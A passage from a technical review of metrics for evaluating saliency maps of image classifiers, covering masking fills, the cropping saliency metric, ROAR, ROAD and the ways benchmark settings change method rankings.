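The real methods in the table above scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on ResNet-50, so this empty map nearly matches them. The area penalty fails because a soft mask can halve its average value without hiding anything.

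They propose replacing average drop with ROAD, which gives the uninformative maps low scores. They also compared the measures on synthetic images of small shapes against busy backgrounds, where the correct region is known. Average drop agreed least with the correct regions, and the new combination, ARCC, agreed best. The test somewhat favours ARCC because it scores maps by cosine similarity to a small region, which, like ARCC, penalises broad maps. On a second synthetic dataset, where the maps were scored differently, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

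Average drop and average increase are still widely used despite these problems. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), lists them among the usual measures for Grad-CAM variants, and *JAFAR* (2025) reports both alongside ADCC.

### A metric that crops instead of masking

Dabkowski and Gal avoid a fill altogether. They draw the tightest rectangle around the marked region, crop the image to it, stretch the crop to the classifier's input size, and record the class probability $p$. If $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image, the saliency metric is

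$$s(a,p)=\log\big(\max(a,0.05)\big)-\log p$$

Lower scores are better. Halving the area lowers the score by 0.69, which exactly offsets the effect of halving the probability. A full image with $p=0.9$ scores 0.11, while a crop of half the area with $p=0.5$ scores 0, so the crop gets the better score even though the classifier is far less sure. The area floor of 0.05 keeps the score from improving without limit as crops shrink.

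The metric scores the rectangle around the marked pixels, so two marked pixels in opposite corners produce a box around the whole image. Keeping only the largest connected region prevents this, but it discards one of the fish in a photograph of two goldfish. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) also objects that a map of a dog's face scores better than a map of the whole dog, because the face is enough for the label. Like any test that keeps only the marked region, the metric doesn't measure whether the map left out other evidence.

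### What changes the scores of trained masking models

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this metric in a large ablation of trained masking models, or maskers. A masker is a small network, trained on many images, that takes a classifier's internal activations as input and outputs a mask. The results don't necessarily apply to methods such as Grad-CAM or RISE, which compute each map without training a second network.

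They trained some maskers against a fixed ResNet-50 and others against a changing pool of classifiers that continued to learn from masked images. Training against a pool can help a masker find everything that some classifier might use, but only a masker trained against the fixed classifier explains one particular classifier. To compute the saliency metric, they thresholded each mask at its mean and drew a bounding box around the largest connected region.

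The training objective could reward a confident correct answer on the kept region, a low class probability on the remainder, or high entropy on the remainder (a prediction spread over many classes). Combining the first and third worked best overall. With a fixed classifier, this pair scored 0.07 on the saliency metric, against 0.09 for the best single objective. Localization error is the percentage of images whose box doesn't match a human-drawn one, and it improved from 34.0 for the best single objective to 33.4 for this pair with a pool.

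They then kept this pair and varied which of ResNet-50's five groups of layers the masker could read. After settling on the last two groups, they tried several fills for the hidden regions during training:

| Layers and fill | Localization error, fixed | Saliency metric, fixed | Average mask, fixed | Localization error, pool | Saliency metric, pool | Average mask, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
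| All five groups | 35.7 | 0.07 | 35.5% | 33.4 | 0.13 | 47.1% |
| Group 1 only | 48.2 | 0.40 | 84.0% | 71.9 | 0.49 | 0.8% |
| Group 3 only | 43.9 | 0.31 | 51.6% | 45.1 | 0.27 | 54.9% |
| Group 5 only | 37.9 | 0.04 | 40.9% | 35.2 | 0.11 | 48.5% |
| Groups 4 and 5 | 36.1 | 0.04 | 37.8% | 33.2 | 0.11 | 46.4% |
| Groups 4 and 5, blur | 36.2 | 0.08 | 36.5% | 34.2 | 0.08 | 42.8% |
| Groups 4 and 5, CA-GAN | 39.4 | 0.11 | 42.4% | 33.6 | 0.12 | 46.7% |
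| Groups 4 and 5, DFNet | 39.6 | −0.03 | 32.7% | 38.7 | 0.01 | 32.3% |

Late layers clearly helped, even though their grids are coarser. The networks CA-GAN and DFNet fill the hidden regions with plausible content. DFNet gave the best saliency metric score in both settings but worsened localization.

DFNet's gain on the metric may come from area alone. The masks made with it were smaller than those made without a fill. If the boxes shrank in the same proportion, the area term would have improved the metric by 0.14 with the fixed classifier and 0.36 with the pool. The metric improved by only 0.07 and 0.10.

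Phang and colleagues chose the best configuration at each stage by localization error, so their final recipe is tuned to match boxes drawn by people. Choosing by the saliency metric would often have led to a different configuration. The fixed classifier scored better on that metric in most rows of the table, while the pool usually had lower localization error.

### The centre of the image as a control

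The same experiments included a mask that always keeps the central half of the image, without using the classifier or the image's content. It still scored −0.09 on the saliency metric, where lower is better, while the best trained masker scored −0.03. The full image scored 0.44.

Because the control's area never changes, its score splits into a fixed area term of −0.70 and the classifier's average log loss, $-\log p$, of 0.61. On the full image, that loss was 0.44. Cropping to the centre therefore made the classifier less confident, lowering the geometric mean probability from about 0.64 to 0.54, but the smaller area improved the score by four times as much as the higher loss worsened it.

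This works because many ImageNet photographs show one large object near the middle, as Dabkowski and Gal also note. A central crop usually contains enough of it for recognition. The control is also a rectangle, so it fills its box, whereas the box around an irregular mask includes pixels that the mask left out.

In the original paper, Dabkowski and Gal's own masker beat the central box. With GoogLeNet, they reported 0.318 for the masker, 0.645 for the box and 1.366 for the full image. Almost all of the box's gain over the full image again came from the area term. Their masker received the correct class label, while those of Phang and colleagues, who also took their test images from ImageNet's training set, did not. ResNet-50 had probably been trained on those images, so it would be confident on almost any large crop, and the score would depend mainly on area.

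A good score on the saliency metric therefore can't by itself show that a map follows the classifier. The centre control fails the localization test, with an error of 68.1 against 36.1 for the fixed-classifier masker that used the last two groups of layers. This shows that the masker finds objects better than a fixed box does, but not that it is faithful to ResNet-50.

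## Experiments that change the masking test itself

Two researchers using the same saliency map and mask size can still get different results if they choose different test settings. Researchers can measure the effect of these settings by computing the maps once and rerunning only the test with different settings. Brunke and colleagues used this approach and found that results for single photographs could reverse. Larger studies show that averages over many images can reverse too.

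### Eleven fills on one network

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing only the fill. For the insertion test, they used 11 fills and 14,000 explanations. Five of the fills are single colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the image's own mean and the dataset's median. Two replace the hidden pixels with random noise, whereas the paper's proposition about linear classifiers uses added noise. Two shuffle the hidden pixels, either across the whole image or within a small area. The last two use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, and scramble either the strengths of the waves or their positions (phases).

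On the ResNet, the ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, while the ranking by insertion score hardly changed. On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion rankings were just as unstable and insertion rankings varied more.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion's stability is misleading. At each step, they measured how far the network's internal features for the partly masked image were from those for the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly bring an out-of-distribution image close to the training data.

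The shapes of the curves partly explain this contrast. In the made-up goldfish example from the first section, 81 per cent of the area under map A's deletion curve comes from hiding the first 40 per cent of the pixels, because the probability is high while the photograph is nearly intact. A good insertion curve rises early and stays high, so its area builds up over nearly all the steps, and at most of them the image still contains a lot of fill.

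A ranking also depends on where two curves differ, which may be where both are low. In that example, 56 per cent of the gap between maps A and B arises after the test has hidden 40 per cent of the pixels. Deletion rankings can therefore depend on heavily masked images much more than those images' share of the area under the curve suggests.

Insertion rankings may be stable across fills because some maps restore one connected region first. The network can recognise such a region against almost any fill, but not scattered pixels. If so, the agreement between fills reflects how compact the maps are and is weak evidence of their faithfulness.

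### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues propose two criteria for a good fill. It should remove information, which they measure by how much the network's raw class scores shrink as the fill covers more of the image. It should also keep the image close to the training data, which they measure with the same nearest-neighbour distance.

Many common fills fail the first criterion. Picard and colleagues' ResNet confidently predicted some class for most images made entirely of fill. A fill can also preserve the picture it is supposed to hide. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden segments. Painting each segment in its own mean colour hid less from the classifier than painting all of them in one colour. The difference grew with the number of segments, since many small segments painted in their mean colours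 form a mosaic of the original image.

Among the existing fills, Picard and colleagues found a trade-off. Those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data.

Inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, does not always escape this trade-off. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful map marks the snow, the test removes it, and the inpainting program fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The class score stays high, so the correct map gets a bad deletion score. In another of their examples, two quite different masks led to reconstructions with the same content and therefore the same score.

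They conclude that a fill should depend on the network but not on the image. To make one, they search for an image that leaves the network's last layer with nothing to work on:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_\varphi\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $r$ holds the average wave strengths of the dataset's images, and $\varphi$ holds the phases that the search adjusts. $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $f_\ell$ gives the activations that enter the last layer. If those activations are all zero, the network's output is only the last layer's constant terms and carries no information about any object. Fixing $r$ keeps the image's texture roughly natural. The resulting fills looked very different across nine ImageNet models, so an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

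The new fill achieved a better trade-off than the existing ones, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. However, both criteria favour it. The search minimises the activations that produce the class scores, so low scores are nearly guaranteed. Picard and colleagues themselves point out that if the activations reach zero, the distance to the training data can't exceed the length of the shortest training feature vector.

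The search also deals with an image made entirely of fill, whereas most of the test uses images that mix fill and photograph, with edges between them. It is still unclear whether the test ranks explanation methods more correctly with the new fill, and whether two runs of the search, which may end in different images, lead to the same ranking.

### What a random order reveals about a fill

Hiding pixels in random order, rather than in the order a saliency map gives, shows how much the fill itself harms the model's predictions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random masks in deletion tests with zero and noise fills to demonstrate the out-of-distribution problem.

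Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, turned this control into a measure of the fill. Their score is the area under the probability curve for the original class when the test hides regions in random order. They compared five fills:

- the dataset's mean colour
- the matching region of a random training image
- a colour drawn from the photograph itself
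- classical inpainting
- inpainting by a diffusion model

The choice of fill changed the random-order area most, typically by 0.188. The number of regions changed it by 0.074, the choice of network by 0.055 and the shape of the regions by 0.037. The network recognised the image better with a few large regions when the fill was simple, but with many small ones when the fill was inpainting, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly.

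Training also affected how a model reacted to patches of mean colour. A standard ResNet-50 quickly lost confidence, but one trained on much more heavily altered images kept recognising the object when much of the picture was plain colour. A person can't tell from a masked image which of these will happen.

Blücher and colleagues treat a high random-order area as a sign that the fill is reliable, since the network can still use the evidence that remains. Picard and colleagues would treat the same result as a possible failure to remove information. Either reading can be correct. If a test hides a random half of a goldfish, the network should stay fairly confident when the fill is harmless, but it will also stay confident when the fill redraws the missing half.

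A comparison with a vision transformer helps to separate the two explanations, because the transformer can skip hidden patches, and skipping them can't restore anything. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion inpainting and skipping patches gave similar curves and similar internal features. This suggests that inpainting restores little when the hidden patches are chosen at random. It doesn't rule out the husky problem, in which the map selects all the snow near the animal and leaves other snow for the inpainter to copy.

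### Combining both removal orders

The random-order area also limits how much a map can improve on chance. Call it $R$, and let $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ be the areas when the test hides the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked regions first. A map's two gains over a random order, and their sum, are

$$(R-A_{\text{most}})+(A_{\text{least}}-R)=A_{\text{least}}-A_{\text{most}}$$

The first gain can't exceed $R$, and the second can't exceed $1-R$. A fill that ruins the image quickly therefore leaves little room for differences in the deletion test, and one that hardly disturbs the network leaves little room in the other. Blücher and colleagues call the sum the symmetric relevance gain. Made-up numbers for a single map show how it can stay constant while its parts change:

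| | Disruptive fill | Mild fill |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, $R$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Highest-ranked first | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Gain, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Gain, lowest-ranked first | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sum of gains | 0.45 | 0.45 |

They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 versions of the test, one for each combination of the five fills, four region counts and two ResNets. In each version they ranked six explanation methods and a random order. The 40 versions gave 17 different rankings when they hid the highest-ranked regions first, 23 when they hid the lowest-ranked first, and only 7 when they used the combined score. Those 7 differed mainly in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

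The variances for LRP show why this works. Over the 40 versions, the variance was 0.0110 for the first gain, 0.0128 for the second and 0.0005 for their sum. For the sum to vary so little, the two gains must have a correlation of about −0.98. The room to show LRP's advantage shrank in one test as it grew in the other.

Blücher and colleagues also examined what happens when an explanation method's baseline matches the fill. For Shapley values on 25 regions, the matching baseline gave the best combined score under three of the four fills they compared. A mismatch lowered the score by as much as 0.072. With a classical inpainting fill, however, Shapley values outscored LRP even with the worst baseline they tried, 0.40 to 0.35.

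### Why the combined score still depends on the fill

Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 methods and 10 fills on their ResNet-50 and found that rankings by the combined score still changed with the fill. They describe the combined score as no more stable than deletion or insertion alone.

A linear classifier shows why combining the orders can't solve the problem in general. A pixel that disappears early in one order disappears late in the reverse order, so each pixel stays hidden for the same total time over the two curves. The areas then have a fixed sum, whatever the map:

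$$A_{\text{most}}+A_{\text{least}}=f(x)+f(x_{\text{fill}})$$

The combined score is therefore $f(x)+f(x_{\text{fill}})-2A_{\text{most}}$, which ranks maps exactly as the deletion score does. The three-pixel classifier from the theory section gives these combined scores, where higher is better:

| Fill | Order 3-2-1 | Order 2-3-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Grey | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Changing the fill still reverses the ranking, because it changes which pixel matters most. The combined score corrects for a fill that leaves one of the tests too little room to separate the methods, but not for a fill that changes what the test measures.

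Picard and colleagues suggest that the disagreement also arose because the fills in the earlier study removed too little information. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because those fills included patches from other training images, which made the network lose confidence quickly. The number of methods also matters. Twelve methods have more close competitors than six, and a chart of ranks doesn't distinguish a swap between near-equals from a swap between a good method and a bad one. Publishing the scores behind the ranks would show how much of the instability is serious.

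### When fewer steps look like a better score

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much someone could manipulate a result by choosing only among settings that other researchers already use. They combined three step sizes, three fills (normal noise, uniform noise and blur) and the choice of whether to normalise the map's scores, which makes 18 combinations. The step sizes were 14, 28 and 56 pixels for three datasets of small images and 112, 224 and 448 pixels for ImageNet.

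One of the collections was MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 handwritten digits, which they explained for a small convolutional network. With 28 pixels per step, the deletion scores over 1,000 digits were as follows, and lower is better:

| Fill | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

The plain gradient ranks first when the masked regions are filled with noise, and LRP ranks first when they are filled with blur. Both rows use the same maps and the same step size, so the fill causes the reversal.

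A score of 25.19 is also too large to be the area under a probability curve whose horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, since that area can't exceed 1. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a 28-pixel step gives 28 outputs, with 27 strips between them. The score makes sense if the program counted each strip as one unit wide. The area would then grow with the number of steps, even if the curve kept its shape.

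Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for settings that favoured one method over the other two. Their MNIST results fit this explanation closely. The step sizes in the last three rows below are inferred from the scores:

| MNIST result | Pixels per step | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP | Scores divided by number of strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard settings | 28 | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 | 0.93, 0.75, 0.89 |
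| Blur | 28 | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 | 0.72, 0.85, 0.92 |
| Tuned for KernelSHAP | 56 | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 | 0.93, 0.75, 0.89 |
| Tuned for the plain gradient | 14 | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 | 0.93, 0.76, 0.90 |
| Tuned for LRP | 14 | 37.79 | 46.23 | 50.77 | 0.69, 0.84, 0.92 |

After the division, the results tuned for KernelSHAP and for the plain gradient are almost identical to the standard result, so the tuning changed only the units. The result tuned for LRP matches the blurred fill, so that tuning changed the curve itself.

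The same problem inflates the reported gains from tuning one method at a time. Doubling the step size roughly halves any score, so a search for the lowest score will choose the largest step. LRP's best score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, or 69 per cent. Dividing these scores by their respective numbers of strips, 27 and 13, gives 0.93 and 0.60, a fall of 35 per cent. On ImageNet, the same correction reduces a reported fall of 68 per cent to 36 per cent. The remaining gains are still large and must come mostly from the fill.

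Step size had almost no effect on the MNIST averages once the units matched. Blücher and colleagues found a larger effect for the number of regions. The two results are compatible because region size affects what the masked images look like, whereas the number of pixels per step only affects how often the test samples a curve.

Normalising a map with its mean and standard deviation leaves the pixel order, and so the deletion score, unchanged. The order can change if the program then takes absolute values. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2 after subtracting the mean, and their absolute values are 2, 0 and 2, so the lowest-ranked pixel now ties for first place. A paper that reports normalisation therefore also needs to state whether absolute values were taken before or after it.

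### Averaging ranks over many settings

As a defence against manipulation, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank. For each combination of settings $a$ in the allowed set $A$, they rank the $M$ methods from 0 (lowest deletion score) to $M-1$, divide by $M$, and average:

$$r_m=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

The measure uses ranks within each setting, so differences in units don't affect it. Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41, where lower is better. But KernelSHAP came first on a collection of clothing images.

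The published spreads are hard to interpret. For LRP on chest X-rays, the paper reports 0.21 ± 0.00. A spread of 0.00 implies that the rank never changed, but with three methods an unchanging rank must give 0, 0.33 or 0.67, so at least one of the two numbers can't be right.

Averaging ranks over several settings prevents a researcher from picking the one setting that favors a method, but the researcher can still manipulate the result by choosing which settings to include. On MNIST, the plain gradient ranks first with uniform noise and second with blur, while LRP ranks last with uniform noise and first with blur. Counting ranks from 0 and before dividing by $M$, the gradient has the better average, 0.5 against 1. Suppose the researcher adds two more blur widths that give the same order as the first. LRP's average falls to 0.5 and the gradient's rises to 0.75. Each of the four fills looks reasonable,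 but LRP now ranks higher because the three blurs are nearly the same test and are counted separately.

The 18 combinations in the study have a similar weakness. If step size and normalisation rarely change the order of the methods, the combinations mostly repeat the three fills and add little new evidence. Ranks also don't show how far one method leads another, and they depend on which other methods are compared. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, along with the computation needed to run every combination and the expertise needed to choose the allowed set.

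### Wafer maps with a zero and a blurred fill

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows how a change of fill can affect a practical conclusion. Its classifiers look for defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using 64×64 maps that mark each chip as normal or defective. The study paired each of four networks with a method suited to it and ran the deletion test with two fills:

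| Network and method | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The two transformers, ViT and Swin, rank first and second with a zero fill and third and fourth with blur. The paper calls this a reversal of the family ordering, although the order within each pair stays the same. The comparison uses 198 images and one trained network of each kind, so the 0.007 difference between ViT and Swin under blur means little, but ViT's performance drops much too far to dismiss for this reason.

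The paper suggests that blur leaves compact defects partly visible. A zero fill completely erases a small cluster of defective chips because zero is the value of the empty background. Blurring the cluster mixes it with its neighbours and may leave enough for the classifier to recognise. This especially affects attention rollout because it marks small, scattered spots.

The table also compares different classifiers, and a deletion score depends on how each one reacts to the fill. Under the zero fill, Grad-CAM barely beat a random pixel order on the ResNet (0.486 against 0.498) and did worse than random on the DenseNet (0.544 against 0.508). The ResNet's first place under blur may therefore mean only that this classifier loses confidence quickly on blurred wafers. Running the random order with the blurred fill would test that, and comparing gains over random would be fairer than comparing raw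 scores.

RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks with the zero fill, far better than the methods in the table. Since RISE also hides regions by setting them to zero, its baseline matched the fill, and the wafer results don't show how much of its lead would survive a blurred one. A match doesn't guarantee success, however. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, RISE's deletion scores were poor:

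| Mask grid | Images | ViT-Tiny | Swin-Tiny | ResNet18 with attention | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 200 | 0.656 | 0.709 | 0.886 | 0.938 |
| 16×16 | 50 | 0.989 | 0.855 | 0.893 | 0.960 |
| 32×32 | 50 | 0.914 | 0.795 | 0.839 | 0.939 |

The paper concludes that a coarse mask grid doesn't explain the poor scores, because finer grids didn't systematically improve them. But the first row averages 200 images and the others only 50. If the smaller sample contained harder objects, the scores would rise even if the finer grid made better maps. The finer grids also have many more cells to estimate from the same number of masks, assuming the study kept its usual 4,000, so their maps were probably noisier. The two 50-image rows suggest that finer grids may help, since moving from the 16×16 grid to the 32×32 grid improved the score on all four networks.

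## Tests with classifiers retrained or adapted to masked images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wanted to separate the effect of hiding evidence from the effect of making images look unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent on intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on masked ones, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, so most of the original network's failure came from the images being unfamiliar, not from missing evidence.

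### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this idea into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map of every training and test image, using the original classifier.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of every image, such as the top 30 per cent, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the masked training images.
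4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images. Lower accuracy counts as a better map.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" used ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food-101 (75,750 photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds). One version of its test hid the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels ranked most important, and another hid the same shares of those ranked least important. With 18 ways of ranking pixels, this made 540 masked datasets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 networks.

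Few researchers have the computing power to retrain a classifier for every setting they want to compare. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five shares of masked pixels, with three runs each. These 120 training runs would have been too many on ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

### Three ways to combine the same noisy gradients

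ROAR's most striking result about a setting concerns how SmoothGrad combines its samples. If $g_k$ is a pixel's gradient in the $k$th noisy copy and $\bar g$ is the average over $n$ copies, the three versions are

$$\text{plain}=\bar g,\qquad \text{squared}=\frac1n\sum_k g_k^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac1n\sum_k(g_k-\bar g)^2$$

The squared score equals the variance plus the square of the plain score. A pixel with gradients of 3 and −3 has a plain score of 0, a squared score of 9 and a variance of 9. For a pixel with gradients of 1 and 1, these values are 1, 1 and 0. Plain SmoothGrad therefore ranks the second pixel higher, and the other two versions rank the first one higher.

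Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies for all three. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in percent. On intact images, accuracy was 84.54% on Food-101 and 66.65% on Birdsnap.

| Ranking | Food-101, 10% hidden | 50% hidden | 90% hidden | Birdsnap, 10% hidden | 50% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.66 | 75.80 | 68.37 | 60.11 | 51.10 | 38.12 |
| Single gradient | 83.79 | 83.09 | 78.36 | 62.12 | 58.29 | 56.08 |
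| Plain SmoothGrad | 83.97 | 83.97 | 83.14 | 65.44 | 65.33 | 65.02 |
| Squared | 79.29 | 64.83 | 8.34 | 42.88 | 32.98 | 12.40 |
| Variance | 79.55 | 67.40 | 15.69 | 41.71 | 33.24 | 9.23 |

Plain SmoothGrad did worse than both a random ranking and the single gradient, though it took 15 times as much computation as the single gradient. The other two versions did far better than random. The pattern on ImageNet was similar.

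The sign of the gradient probably explains much of plain SmoothGrad's failure. On Food-101, networks retrained on only the top tenth of pixels in its ranking reached 83.30 per cent accuracy, and those retrained on only the bottom tenth reached 83.14, compared with about 68 for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking are therefore unusually informative, which would be expected if strongly positive gradients are at the top, strongly negative ones at the bottom and unimportant pixels in between. ROAR hides the top pixels first, so the retrained network can still use the bottom ones.

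But sign can't explain everything. Squaring a single gradient ranks its pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, and Hooker and colleagues found that squaring made the single gradient only slightly better than random. Sampling noise may matter too. Suppose a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across noisy copies of the image. The average over 15 copies then has a typical error of 0.26 and the wrong sign about 35 per cent of the time. The average square is close to 1, with an error of about 0.4, so it separates this pixel from one with tiny gradients much more reliably. More copies might help plain SmoothGrad, but Hooker and colleagues didn't try them.

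### When the retrained network uses other evidence

ROAR evaluates the map with a network that the map doesn't explain. Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset whose images each show the same picture twice, side by side, and a classifier that uses only the left copy. A faithful map marks the left copy. If ROAR masks it in every image, the new network learns to use the right one and loses no accuracy, so a perfectly faithful map gets the worst possible result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ and that redundant evidence can hide a map's merit. Partly for this reason, they test masking several different shares of the pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies are gone.

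Their own argument for retraining shows the same difference. They made artificial data with 16 inputs,

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the class depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is noise shared by all the inputs, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise in each. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four inputs carry $z$. They then removed the other 12 inputs first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear classifier lost accuracy quickly. With retraining, it lost none until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

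The classifier does rely on those 12 inputs, however. With enough data, its least-squares weights are proportional to

$$a-d\,\frac{d\cdot a}{\lVert d\rVert^2+0.01}$$

The 12 inputs have $a_i=0$ but generally nonzero weights. They contain the shared noise, and the classifier uses them to subtract it from the other four. Hiding them prevents this subtraction, so the drop in accuracy correctly reflects this classifier's reliance on them. ROAR instead measures how well a network could identify the class from the remaining inputs.

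### How the shape of a mask can reveal the class

Retraining also creates a problem that ordinary masking tests don't have, because the new network can learn to classify images by their masks. Suppose every photograph shows one goldfish, and the task is to decide whether it is on the left or the right. A faithful map marks the fish, and the test covers it with grey. The grey patch is then on the left in one class and on the right in the other, so the new network reaches 100 per cent accuracy without the fish, and ROAR rates the map as useless.

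The leak can also reward a worthless map. If a method marks pixels at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other, regardless of content, a network retrained on the kept pixels can read the label from their position. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give both examples and split the information that the masked image $x'$ holds about the class $C$ into three terms, where $M$ is the mask:

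$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information about the class that the image adds once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals about the class, and the third is what the mask would still add once the masked image has been seen. In the goldfish example, the mask gives one bit, enough to decide between two classes. With a grey fill, the network can see the mask, so the terms are 0, 1 and 0, and the masked image reveals the class. If the fill matched the background exactly, the terms would be 0, 1 and 1, and the network could only guess.

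Rong and colleagues measured how much class information the masks leak on real photographs by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85 per cent for a network given the full photographs. Another network identified the pixels filled with the mean colour almost without error, so a retrained classifier could probably detect the mask too.

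A mask may leak class information even without a recognisable outline. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, use simple logical datasets in which the relevant inputs are known. They report that every method analysed in their earlier work encoded some class information in the order of its scores, and that this information was more complex than the outline of an object. Any rule that masks the highest-scoring inputs can pass such information on to a retrained model. These datasets show that the leak can occur without image shapes, but because they are artificial, they don't show how large it is in photographs.

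### Remove and debias

ROAD, or "remove and debias", is the test that Rong and colleagues propose instead. It makes the mask harder to see by estimating each hidden pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

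The ROAD study ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by hiding the highest-ranked pixels first and once by hiding the lowest-ranked first. On CIFAR-10 with retraining, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 with a mean-colour fill to 0.61 with ROAD's new fill. Without retraining, it rose from 0.01 to 0.58. The new fill also made the rankings depend less on retraining. When the test hid the top pixels first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

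Rankings that agree can still come from very different accuracies. For SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the accuracies in per cent after hiding the top pixels were:

| Fill and training | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour, original network | 21.99 | 14.67 | 10.90 |
| Mean colour, retrained | 75.62 | 74.95 | 65.18 |
| Neighbour average, original network | 54.05 | 45.63 | 24.55 |
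| Neighbour average, retrained | 67.28 | 67.52 | 60.37 |

With half the pixels hidden, the new fill shrinks the gap between the original and retrained networks from 60 points to 22. The remaining gap suggests that many of the images still fall outside the original network's training distribution.

Changing the fill also changed which version of SmoothGrad did best. With retraining and a mean-colour fill, plain SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients came last of four variants when the test hid the top pixels first. With the new fill it came first, ahead of the single estimate, the squared version and the variance version. Hooker and colleagues found the reverse with a mean-colour fill on larger images, so the advantage of squaring may depend on the fill, the data or both.

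ROAD's consistency was much weaker on Food-101. Without retraining, the correlation between the two hiding orders fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with the new fill. Rong and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease and point out that the curves lie close together, so small differences can change the ranks. That may be true, but the two orders did not give consistent rankings on this dataset. Retraining still made little difference to the ranking, with correlations of 0.81 for both orders.

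### Why blurred maps score well

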